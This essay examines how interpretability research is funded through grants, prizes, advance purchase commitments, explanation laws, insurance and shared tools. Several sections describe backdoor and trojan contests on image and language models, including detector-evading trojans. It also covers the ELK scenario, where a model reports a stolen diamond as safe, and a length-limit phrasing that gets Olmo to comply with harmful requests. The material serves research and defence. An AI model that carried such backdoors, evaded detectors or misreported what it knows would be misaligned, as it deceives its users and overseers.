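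*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by one of its fellows, made broader requests. It called for the government to name interpretability as a strategic priority in its national AI research plan, and for Congress to fund it through grants, tax credits, prizes and purchase commitments. It also proposed research agreements in which agencies would look for security weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability experts would try to fix them.

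The memo's third proposal was for agencies to prefer interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses, which they could do by counting a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose one system costs $10 million and another costs $11 million, but staff can diagnose the second one's failures much faster. If the agency expects undiagnosed failures to cost $2 million with the first system and $500,000 with the second, the second is cheaper overall, at $11.5 million against $12 million. Those losses are hard to estimate, however. According to the memo, there is no agreed ranking of interpretability yet, and without one a supplier could win the preference with explanations that merely sound good.

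AI Forge goes some way towards several of these requests.

| Request | Made by | What AI Forge provides |
|---|---|---|
| More public research money | Both | Grants, but for a year at a time |
| Dedicated computing | Bau and colleagues | Cloud computing and model credits for winning teams |
| A working group on standards for access | Bau and colleagues | No standards group, though CAISI takes part |
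| Agreements with companies and interpretability organisations | Federation of American Scientists | Companies advise and supply resources; universities do the research |
| Preference for interpretable systems in government purchases | Federation of American Scientists | Nothing, since it only funds research |

These overlaps don't show that the proposals caused the programme. The Action Plan's request came four months after the paper by Bau and colleagues, and other people were making similar arguments at the time. The plan also grouped interpretability with control and robustness, which neither proposal had recommended in that form.

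CAISI, now called CAISSI, could still take on more of this work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the government's main contact for companies that want to test systems or collaborate on research. Bau and colleagues wanted to put their working group at NIST, the standards agency that the centre belongs to. If the centre also hosted that group, it would be well placed to negotiate white-box access for university teams, which is probably what AI Forge most lacks.

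### Short grants for slow questions

The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites Amodei's estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. It compares this with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027, and concludes that governments will have to choose between using powerful systems they don't understand and falling behind. Both timelines are guesses, and AI agents that do research might shorten the time interpretability needs. But if Amodei's estimate is even roughly right, no current funder's plans match the time the work would take.

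| Funder or team | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Two weeks for an exploratory idea to show promise |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Immediate use, or use within 6 to 18 months, for much of its work |
| AI Forge | 12 months |
| UKRI | Up to 24 months |
| Schmidt Sciences' call on deception | One to three years |
| DARPA's XAI programme | Four years |

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now favour problems they can make progress on soon, so a government that wanted to fund what companies leave undone could pay for the slower work. AI Forge's first challenge has a very general goal, a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". But a team that must demonstrate something to a council after a year will be tempted to build a tool for one current model. Such a team also can't promise a new doctoral student enough funding to finish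 a degree.

UKRI gives teams more freedom and twice as much time. It won't pay for doctoral students either, and it rules out extensions except for personal reasons, such as illness or parental leave. It hopes promising projects will find other funding afterwards.

Short grants do have advantages in a field that changes this quickly. A funder that had committed to ten years of work on sparse autoencoders would have changed course more slowly than Google DeepMind's team did. Arrow advised trying many approaches early and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in.

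A government could follow that advice by treating one-year grants as the first stage of something longer. Suppose it has $60 million and each project costs $1.5 million a year. It could fund eight projects for five years or, for the same total, fund 20 projects for one year and then continue the best five for another four. The second plan would support more than twice as many ideas and still give five teams long enough to work on something difficult.

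The plan depends on being able to identify the five best projects after a year. If the council chose by the quality of the demonstrations, it could easily continue the projects with the most persuasive explanations instead of the most accurate ones. It would do better to keep some models and test questions hidden, as the organisers of Aletheia's Quest did, and to spend part of the money on people who try to break each team's explanation.

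Researchers would also have to believe that later funding existed before they took on a question that needs five years of work, and AI Forge doesn't yet give them that assurance. A team can apply again in a later round, but its idea has to match that round's challenges, and the number of interpretability challenges fell from five in the first round to two in the second.

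## Prizes, purchase commitments and rules that create demand

A funder who can't tell in advance which research team will succeed can offer a prize to whichever one does. A promise to buy a future product, a law that requires companies to explain their decisions, or an insurance requirement can have a similar effect, because each gives somebody a reason to pay for interpretability. But these arrangements only reward understanding if the payer can recognise it.

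### When paying for results works

OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where the funder knows what it wants but not who can provide it. Researchers often know more about their chances of success than a grant committee does but can't easily prove it, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. The funder also needs an easy way to check solutions. Mathematical proofs usually meet this condition because they are easier to check than to find, but judging a policy idea can be harder than thinking of one.

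Entrants have to pay for their own work until somebody wins. Suppose a prize is worth $1 million, an attempt costs $150,000, and all teams are equally good. If one of them is sure to win, six teams should enter, because each can expect to win about $167,000 on average. A seventh would reduce that average to about $143,000, so it should stay out. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will succeed, only three teams should enter. Some good teams won't enter even at favourable odds, because they don't have $150,000 or can't afford to lose it.

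Contestants may also repeat each other's work, since they have little reason to share a discovery that could help a rival. OscarD suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, provided the winners share their findings. A funder can also cover some costs up front, as Aletheia's Quest did for the teams that created its lies.

The size of a prize may matter less than people expect. A commenter called Austin replied to OscarD that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, lowering their costs and giving them quick feedback. Austin thought some essay prizes with very large payouts achieved less than a popular book review contest.

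### Hiding a flaw for someone to find

"Explain how this model works" is a poor condition for awarding a prize because it doesn't specify which behaviour to explain or in how much detail, and nobody has a correct answer to compare the entries with. Different explanations could also pass the same test, as with the two routes to the right name in the Mary and John task.

Sponsors can get around this by planting the answer. They train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or picture, and then reward whoever finds the trigger. Security researchers call this flaw a trojan or backdoor. The goal is now specific, and the sponsor can check entries against a known answer.

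A prize with a precise goal can still exclude entries that provide the understanding its sponsor wanted. Stephen Casper set two small challenges in which contestants had to work out the hidden rule that had produced a network's training labels. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved one of them without finding the rule. They explained the network's mechanism instead and argued that nobody could practically recover the rule from it. Casper accepted their solution, which an automatic check would have rejected, and he and Neel Nanda donated $1,500 to charity at the winners' request.

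Methods that find planted flaws may also miss natural ones, though ordinary software provides some encouraging evidence. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems found 77% of the flaws planted for the final round, according to CyberScoop, as well as 18 natural flaws.

### Trojans in image models

The Trojan Detection Challenge began in 2022 with image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which contestants had to separate networks with trojans from clean ones. The best entry ranked a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one 99.98% of the time. The best of three existing methods did so 73.7% of the time.

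The winning team, Exness, did this without explaining how any network worked. It calculated summary statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a simple statistical model on them. Another part of the contest, which asked contestants to predict the position and shape of the patch that would set off the trojan, was much harder. The winning team there, HRI, scored 28.4%, where the score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. A sponsor who had paid only for detection would have got a nearly perfect detector and learned very little about the flaws.

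One of Mazeika and colleagues' scoring rules also had a flaw. They asked some contestants to create trojans that would fool three detectors, and gave better marks the lower the detectors scored. This gave contestants an incentive to push two of the detectors below 50%, which is worse than guessing, but a defender could then catch the trojans by reversing those detectors' verdicts. After allowing for this, the winning trojans were still harder to detect than the organisers' own.

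*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held with a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, that tested whether interpretability tools help people find flaws in an image network. The network had 12 known trojans, one of which made it label almost any picture with a smiley emoji on it as a bullfrog. Contestants used their tools to produce ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and 100 people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%, and Jieun Yun's team beat that record.

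The network also contained four secret trojans, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, Yun's and Angus Nicolson's identified all four. Both methods compared the altered network with a clean one, which an outside auditor of a commercial model often can't do. Trojans triggered by a visual style, such as a wood-grain texture over the whole picture, remained hard for people to identify with any method.

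Contestants probably had a stronger reason to enter than the money. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 for the new record and $1,000 for each secret trojan, split among everyone who found it. On those terms, Nicolson's four correct answers earned about $1,117. Successful contestants also became co-authors of the report, which may matter more to a young academic than the prize money.

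Casper and colleagues hoped others would use similar contests to test tools for language models. Later contests have featured language models with planted flaws, but this doesn't show that anyone used the methods that won in 2024.

### Trojans in language models

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had already moved to language models. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants saw all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

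The final score averaged two measures: whether a contestant's triggers produced the harmful outputs, and how closely they matched the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by one of the contestants, reports a best run of 0.987 out of 1 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for matching the triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would score about 0.14 for matching. The run therefore averaged about 0.58, even though it revealed almost nothing about the planted triggers.

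Planting one trigger phrase doesn't make it the only correct answer, because many other phrases also set off the harmful outputs. Each of these phrases is useful to a company that wants to block those outputs, but an investigator who wants to know how somebody tampered with the model needs the planted one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between the two measures grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future research.

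In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, using much larger models and offering $50,000 in prizes. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, entrants got the full weights of three 671-billion-parameter models, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a much smaller model to practise on. Another contestant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, reports cracking some of the models with white-box methods after an approach based on prompts and activations had failed. The contestant also complains that an average user couldn't run a model that big, so the weights were of limited use without a lot of computing power.

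About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, and three fully solved one of the large models. Nobody fully solved the other two, according to an official update relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The practice model's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of pi often worked too, so even the people who planted it had described it too narrowly.

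Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the three large backdoors. At a guessed $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, almost as much as the prizes. The firm may get some of its money back through recruitment. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, about an earlier puzzle, it says that anyone who can solve the puzzle has a decent chance of fitting in there. A contest that helps a company hire doesn't necessarily need a donor.

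Organisers can also make these contests harder to dispute. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes seven models: one for teaching, five decoys and one with a hidden trigger. Before the launch, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer so they could not change it later. The decoys expose methods that raise false alarms. According to the organisers, a couple of existing scanners rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the backdoor.

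### Prizes for ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make a model truthfully report the information it has, a problem the center calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its standard example, an AI system watches a diamond through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the system may have information showing that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers they believed, it may have learned to give the answer a person watching the video would give, that the diamond is safe.

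Because nobody could plant a correct answer to this problem, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed situations in which earlier ideas would fail. A contestant who described a training method that handled all of them earned at least $5,000, even if the judges could break it with a new counterexample. A promising idea that the center hadn't considered could earn $50,000. These rules made an open-ended question more like a game, although the center kept the final decision and admitted that the rules weren't fully precise.

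Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards to eight people. By the end of the contest, the center had awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*. The winners included Sam Marks, Carl Shulman and Victoria Krakovna. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000. The center found some new perspectives and counterexamples, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. It also acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

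The contest may have done more to develop researchers than to produce ideas, and one of its main purposes was to help newcomers understand the problem. At least three of the winners, Marks, Hoagy Cunningham and Adam Jermyn, later worked with Ameisen, Batson and colleagues on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which teams looked for an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. They might well have done this work without the prize. The Alignment Research Center's own approach to ELK later centred on the more mathematical problem of formalising the assumption that things are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

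All four contests held before 2025 were cheap for their sponsors. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* and *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* list the rewards for two of them. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 prizes. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* suggests that many people who signed up in 2023 dropped out. The entry it describes came 7th of 16 on the larger model and 9th of 26 on the smaller one.

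| Contest | Prize money | Who took part | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | $274,000 | 197 proposals | A training method |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | $50,000 | 193 teams joined, 70 submitted | Detectors, descriptions of trojans, or trojans that fool detectors |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 (finding triggers) | $30,000 listed for each of two models, perhaps one shared fund | 309 registrations, 42 ranked entries | Trigger phrases |
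| SaTML, 2024 | Up to $8,000 | Five entries | Pictures or captions, and guesses at secret triggers |

The prizes add up to at most $392,000, about a quarter of the maximum for a single AI Forge project. But this total leaves out the organisers' work and the contestants' unpaid time.

### Martian's mixture of grants and awards

Martian, an interpretability company, announced a $1 million prize in 2025 that combines push and pull funding. Researchers could apply for a grant for a promising project (push) or an award for finished work (pull), so a team without savings could get money before finishing the work. Applications closed on 1 February 2026, so research funded by the grants may only now be appearing.

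Martian wants explanations that generalise beyond the cases researchers used to find them, help with real engineering, cover more of what a model does, and work on the largest models. It chose to focus on models that write code. Researchers can run the code, inspect each step and often check whether the result is correct, so they can ask precise questions about the model that wrote it.

The call favours tests with a known mechanism or a planted secret, and comparisons with simple methods such as probes and prompts. It also asks for checks that fixing one behaviour doesn't break another. These conditions deal with several failures that have embarrassed researchers in the field.

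However, Martian also welcomes mathematical definitions of a faithful explanation and proposals for using interpretability in regulation. A definition can't be tested by whether it detects harmful requests better than a probe, so somebody has to judge how useful it might become. Martian says it will base grants and prizes on how much progress each paper could make on Martian's core problems, which is closer to how a grant committee decides than to a prize for meeting a fixed target.

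This breadth also helps if the field changes direction. OscarD warns that this could happen within a year and make a prize for one approach much less relevant, just as sparse autoencoders became less relevant.

### Promising to buy a tool before it exists

A prize typically pays once, but a company that develops a diagnostic tool needs customers for years. In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to help pay for a set quantity of a future product if it meets a stated standard. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* gives examples from other fields, including Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal.

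Suppose a company could spend $10 million to develop a reliable way to check diagnoses of AI models. Each check would then cost $20,000 to run. Developers would buy 200 checks at $30,000 each, which would leave the company $2 million after running costs. That is less than the $10 million development cost, so the company never develops the method.

Now a foundation promises to pay $50,000 towards each of the first 200 checks if the method passes an independent test and a customer pays the other $30,000. The company would have $12 million left after running costs, enough to cover development and make a $2 million profit. The foundation would pay $10 million if the plan worked and nothing if it failed. In return, it could require the company to keep the price at $30,000 afterwards.

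This is enough only if the company is confident of success. If it has an even chance of failing after spending the $10 million, it needs $20 million from a success to break even on average. The foundation would then have to add $90,000 per check, or $18 million in total. The larger subsidy compensates the company for taking on the risk of failure.

Making the customer pay $30,000 of the price is a useful safeguard. A tool could pass a test on planted trojans by using simple statistics of the weights and then fail on flaws that arise naturally. A developer who has to pay part of the price has some reason to ask whether the tool works on its own models. But if customers can't tell a good diagnosis from a persuasive one, their willingness to pay is weak evidence that the tool works, so the independent test has to be good.

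There may also be too few customers. Vaccines have millions of potential users, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. These companies may build the tool themselves or refuse to give a supplier white-box access, in which case the foundation's promise wouldn't attract suppliers.

Nobody appears to have made an advance purchase commitment for interpretability, although the Federation of American Scientists' memo asked Congress to fund some. OscarD suggests an advance purchase commitment for devices that would restrict a data centre to running AI models instead of training them, because a buyer could specify in detail what such a device must do. *Pulling on AI safety with money* says that institutional funders mostly avoid pull funding because of its difficulties, but suggests that careful planning could overcome them.

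### Legal duties to explain a decision

A law can create demand for interpretability without public spending on research. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the lender only has to name the main factors, such as length of employment, not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

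Amodei describes the opacity of AI models as a legal barrier to their use in mortgage decisions. Suppose a bank could earn an extra $5 million a year with a better model but can't lawfully use it until it can explain the model's decisions. A method that produced acceptable explanations would be worth up to $5 million a year to the bank.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation if they are significantly harmed by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the output.

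Neither law specifically requires anyone to identify the internal mechanism that produced a decision. A lender might use a simpler model, or change an applicant's details one at a time to see which changes affect the score. Both methods can produce reasons without access to a language model's internals, so these duties may create much less demand for interpretability research than Amodei's example suggests.

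A duty to explain can even leave applicants worse off, although people may value a reason for its own sake. Suppose an opaque model wrongly rejects 50 out of 1,000 creditworthy people, a simpler model that the bank can explain wrongly rejects 80, and the law makes the bank switch to the simpler one. If the explanations help 20% of those 80 people get their rejections reversed, 64 still don't get a loan, 14 more than before. The duty reduces wrongful rejections only if the explanations help more than 37.5% of the 80 get their rejections reversed.

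Competition can produce a similar result. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues model two companies that compete for customers with different needs. They find that requiring fully transparent explanations can make both the companies and their customers worse off. This is a theoretical possibility, not an estimate of the effects of the American or European law.

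Weak enforcement could also increase demand for the wrong product. If the regulator accepts untested explanations, most banks will buy those because they are cheaper.

In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to make companies scan their models for problems, because it wasn't clear what the law should require. He preferred that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Competitors could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which companies were behaving more responsibly. A disclosure rule creates little demand for interpretability by itself, but it is less likely than a scanning requirement to lock companies into a method that doesn't work.

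### An insurer that pays for research

Insurance could create a buyer with a financial interest in preventing accidents at several companies at once. Trout proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialised mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The requirement would exclude routine accidents, for which market pressure already works better, and would bar a developer from using an insurer it had set up only for itself. Trout thinks such a mutual probably won't emerge without a legal requirement.

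A mutual insurer could solve the cost-sharing problem among developers. Compulsory premiums could work like the enforceable agreement in the earlier worked example, which raised five companies' research spending from $19 million to $99 million. No company could read the results without paying. The insurer would also want to share useful methods with every member, because any member's accident would cost it money.

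However, the insurer saves money only on harm it would have had to pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, and interpretability research would reduce that chance to 0.9%. Expected damage would fall by $20 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $2 billion, expected claims would fall by only $2 million a year, so the insurer wouldn't spend $5 million a year on the research, even though society would gain $20 million.

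A higher limit would give the insurer more reason to fund research, but it could also make developers less careful, because the insurer would pay for more of their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers bear part of each loss, monitoring their behaviour and charging riskier companies more. Some of these measures could create further demand for interpretability. If a good diagnosis cut a developer's annual premium by $3 million, the developer would be willing to pay $2 million for it.

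The insurer would first need evidence that a diagnosis makes an accident less likely. A car insurer can compare thousands of crashes, but there are no similar records of catastrophic AI accidents. Tests on planted flaws might be the best substitute, but they have all the weaknesses that the contests revealed. An insurer might reasonably spend its research budget on computer security instead, where the benefits are easier to measure.

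Insurance has a mixed record in other industries. Trout cites cases where insurers funded safety research and spread good practices, but also others where they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information. A single insurer wouldn't have to compete on price, but it would also have no competitor to show that its prices or research choices were wrong. Researchers could also become as dependent on it as they now are on Coefficient Giving. Trout considers several objections to insurance, including the difficulty of pricing the risk, lobbying by insurers, and the danger that insurance will replace direct regulation.

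The insurer's researchers would also need to examine the members' models to produce useful diagnoses. Developers might resist this, since their competitors would be part-owners of the insurer. But a government that made insurance compulsory could also make white-box access a condition of cover, so a developer that refused the researchers access would lose its insurance.

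## Free tools, open models and shared computing

Most of the funding described so far goes to particular people for particular research. A funder can also pay once for something that makes research cheaper for everyone, such as software, a trained interpretability tool or a shared computer. Copying a trained tool costs almost nothing, so by Arrow's reasoning its owner should give it away. But then nobody who benefits has to help pay for it.

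### Building a tool once instead of fifty times

In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The collection has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ in how many features are active at once (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). The project used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations.

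A single autoencoder is inexpensive. One of the wider ones can process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older chips, so 8 billion activations take about a day. The expense comes from covering three places in every layer (each successive stage of a model's processing), as Google did for the two smaller models. Researchers need that coverage to follow a behaviour through the whole model.

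The total cost isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is about 6.3 × 10²². An Nvidia H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 44,000 hours, which costs about $110,000 at $2.50 an hour, the price Goodfire uses in its own estimates. Two months of storage at a guessed $10 per terabyte per month adds $450,000. Two person-years of labour, at the earlier guess of $500,000 each, would add $1 million, though the paper has ten authors, so two person-years could easily be too low.

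If fifty research groups want these autoencoders and Google shares them, each group still has to spend about two weeks of a researcher's time, or $20,000, learning to use them.

| | Built once and shared ($m) | Built separately by 50 groups ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| Storage | 0.45 | 22.5 |
| Labour to build | 1.0 | 50 |
| Learning to use someone else's tool | 1.0 | – |
| Total | 2.56 | 78 |

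The difference of about $75 million, which is more than the estimated annual cost of the whole field's staff, overstates the benefit of sharing because fifty groups would never each spend $1.6 million on the same collection. If the collection is worth $100,000 to each group, none of them will build it, and all fifty will do something cheaper. Sharing then produces $5 million of value at a cost of $2.56 million, a net gain of about $2.4 million from research that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

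Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, covering all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, nearly five times as much as before. The collection also includes tools that follow a computation across several layers, which take especially large amounts of computing to train. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with the simplest approach, doubling a model's layers quadruples the computing these tools need. The researchers found ways to reduce this, but still trained the most complete cross-layer tools only for the two smallest models, so anyone who wants them for the largest Gemma has to find other funding.

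### What the main projects supply

An interpretability experiment usually requires extra code between the steps of a model's computation, to read or change its internal activity. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, provides models with access points already built in. NNsight gives similar access to almost any model written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. In a demonstration from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), forcing three neurons in a Llama model to a high value makes it write "lie" where it would have written "truth". This takes three lines of code instead of six. More usefully, adding one short instruction runs the same experiment on a much larger remote computer.

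That computer belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the project at Northeastern University that also helped run Aletheia's Quest. Normally, a researcher who rents time on a supercomputer has to load a private copy of the model. NDIF keeps one copy running and lets many people send it short experiments. Fifty researchers who each need ten minutes a day can share one copy for a little over eight hours, instead of occupying fifty machines that mostly sit idle.

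The NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. By August 2025, the NSF had committed $6.2 million under an award that runs until April 2028, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government spending. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 graphics chips, including eight H200s, the more powerful kind. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models on offer, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, most of the memory on the eight H200s. This is presumably why NDIF keeps smaller models ready and loads the largest on request.

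NDIF counts 32 papers that used its service, and over 110 when it includes papers that used NNsight. The $6.2 million grant works out to about $194,000 for each of the 32 papers, but this isn't a fair price because the grant also pays for the software behind the other papers and a training programme with a network of 63 universities. The figure also doesn't measure whether the papers' explanations were right. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that users of the NSF-funded machines need an American affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

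Neuronpedia, which former Apple engineer Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets researchers use trained interpretability tools in a web browser. They can look up a feature, see which text activates it, read an automatically generated description, and try steering a model with the feature. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site held more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models by March 2025.

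Anthropic's circuit-tracer, which diagrams the features that led a model to a particular answer, draws on several of these projects. According to Anthropic, two members of its fellows programme wrote the software, and the organisation behind Neuronpedia built the browser version. For Google's Gemma models, circuit-tracer uses transcoders from Gemma Scope, which imitate a step of the model's computation using readable features. This saved Anthropic from having to train its own transcoders for Gemma and Google from having to write the tracing software.

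Other projects publish materials from a model's training along with its final weights. EleutherAI's Pythia (2023) is a family of small models of different sizes, trained on the same public data in the same order and released with copies saved at many points during training. Ai2 releases the data and saved copies for its larger and more capable Olmo models, and also publishes the training recipes and tests.

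| Project | What it supplies | Who pays | Known cost | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF and NNsight | Remote access to large models, and software | NSF | $9 million grant | Over 110 papers |
| Gemma Scope | Trained autoencoders | Google | Perhaps $1.6 million for the first version | Anthropic's circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia |
| Neuronpedia | Exploration in a browser | Several donors | $250,000 requested for one year | Releases from Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
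| Olmo | Models with data and recipes | Ai2 | – | Studies by Goodfire and Georgia Tech |

### Tracing harmful answers through Olmo's training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, is a good test of how useful this extra openness is. It examines the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. The model refuses when a user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it is much more likely to comply if the user adds "no more than 50 words". Ai2 had published copies of the model from before and after preference training, the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The later copy complied with requests like this much more often, so preference training seemed the most likely cause.

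Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that the earlier copy refused and the later copy answered. They fed both responses to the earlier copy and measured the difference in its internal activity. They used the average difference as a probe for the change in behaviour. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the better-marked and worse-marked answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the better-marked answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the other refused.

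This ranking could have been a coincidence, so the researchers changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers to 120 new prompts by 63% without lowering scores on the general tests they ran. Swapping the two labels on those pairs cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data, and removing the answers from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

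Ranking the data with an existing probe cost about $30 in computing, not including the cost of retraining the model. Asking GPT-5 mini to judge each pair cost $500, and a method that estimates each pair's influence on training cost about $320. Both alternatives worked better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, but worse when they removed 30,000. The researchers correctly predicted the effect of an intervention and beat a simple method at most removal sizes, two tests that much interpretability research fails.

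A later study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), tried to predict problems before training. It used sparse autoencoders to find concepts that distinguish better answers from worse ones in Dolci, Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned. Most of the experiments trained Meta's Llama models on Dolci, so Ai2's data helped researchers understand another developer's models.

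To check the method, the researchers planted a flaw by adding goblins to some training answers until the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. They then found the cause and removed the effect. They also found problems that nobody had planted. Training on Dolci taught models to invent web links on sensitive subjects and to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also made them more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, which few people would think to test for. The fixes for the links and the flattery only partly worked, even though the researchers had found the cause.

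Goodfire could have found the harmful answers with only the finished weights, but the rest of the work depended on other things Ai2 had published. The researchers used the earlier copy to find when the problem began, the data to identify the suspicious pairs, and the recipe to train the model again without them. Companies that release open-weight models usually provide the finished weights but not the training data, which rules out most of this work.

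Other groups have used the same materials for different questions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to trace a model's social reasoning, such as its ability to interpret people's beliefs, to the documents it read in training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used Olmo's data to examine models with planted behaviours. When the researchers generated the training data differently, the planted behaviour became harder to detect and the ranking of training methods changed. Prize sponsors and others who judge interpretability tools by planted flaws may therefore get results that depend on how the flaws were planted.

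### Why companies give their tools away

Google DeepMind and Anthropic released these tools when they could have kept them private. McDougall and colleagues say the research that followed the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to release a second, and that they want to speed up other people's work. Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing circuit-tracer and said it looked forward to improvements by people outside the company.

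Neuronpedia credits three people with a January 2026 update that extended circuit-tracer to Gemma 3. They include Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, the lead author of NNsight, and David Chanin, who develops another free library. In 2025, several organisations jointly replicated Anthropic's circuit tracing. Four teams, according to Neuronpedia, divided up the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder, which no single team would have wanted to do alone.

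A company may therefore gain from releasing a free tool, even if it counts only its own benefit. Suppose Google spends $1.6 million on a collection of autoencoders, and outsiders use it to write fifty papers. If ten of those papers each save Google $200,000 of research, it saves $2 million, more than it spent. Google also gets more people studying Gemma instead of a rival's model, and job candidates who already know its tools.

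The same reasoning explains what companies keep private. Tools for small open-weight models reveal little about a company's best products, but Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude might reveal more. Goodfire published its findings about Olmo and a way to explore the data, but it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells. In effect, Ai2 paid for data that Goodfire turned into a product, and other researchers got a paper they could check. That seems fair, but it doesn't help fund future Olmo models.

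### Who pays to keep a tool working

For as long as people use a free tool, someone has to fix errors, answer questions, pay for servers and adapt the tool to each new model. In early 2024 Lin asked donors for $250,000 to keep Neuronpedia running for a year, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Servers and databases cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month, and most of the rest was for taxes, contractors and Lin's living costs. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and support. By 9 February the earlier grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills personally.

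The Long-Term Future Fund then funded Neuronpedia but has since closed. Neuronpedia has had other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it could survive the closure. Still, a service that many researchers rely on shouldn't have to depend on its founder's savings between grants.

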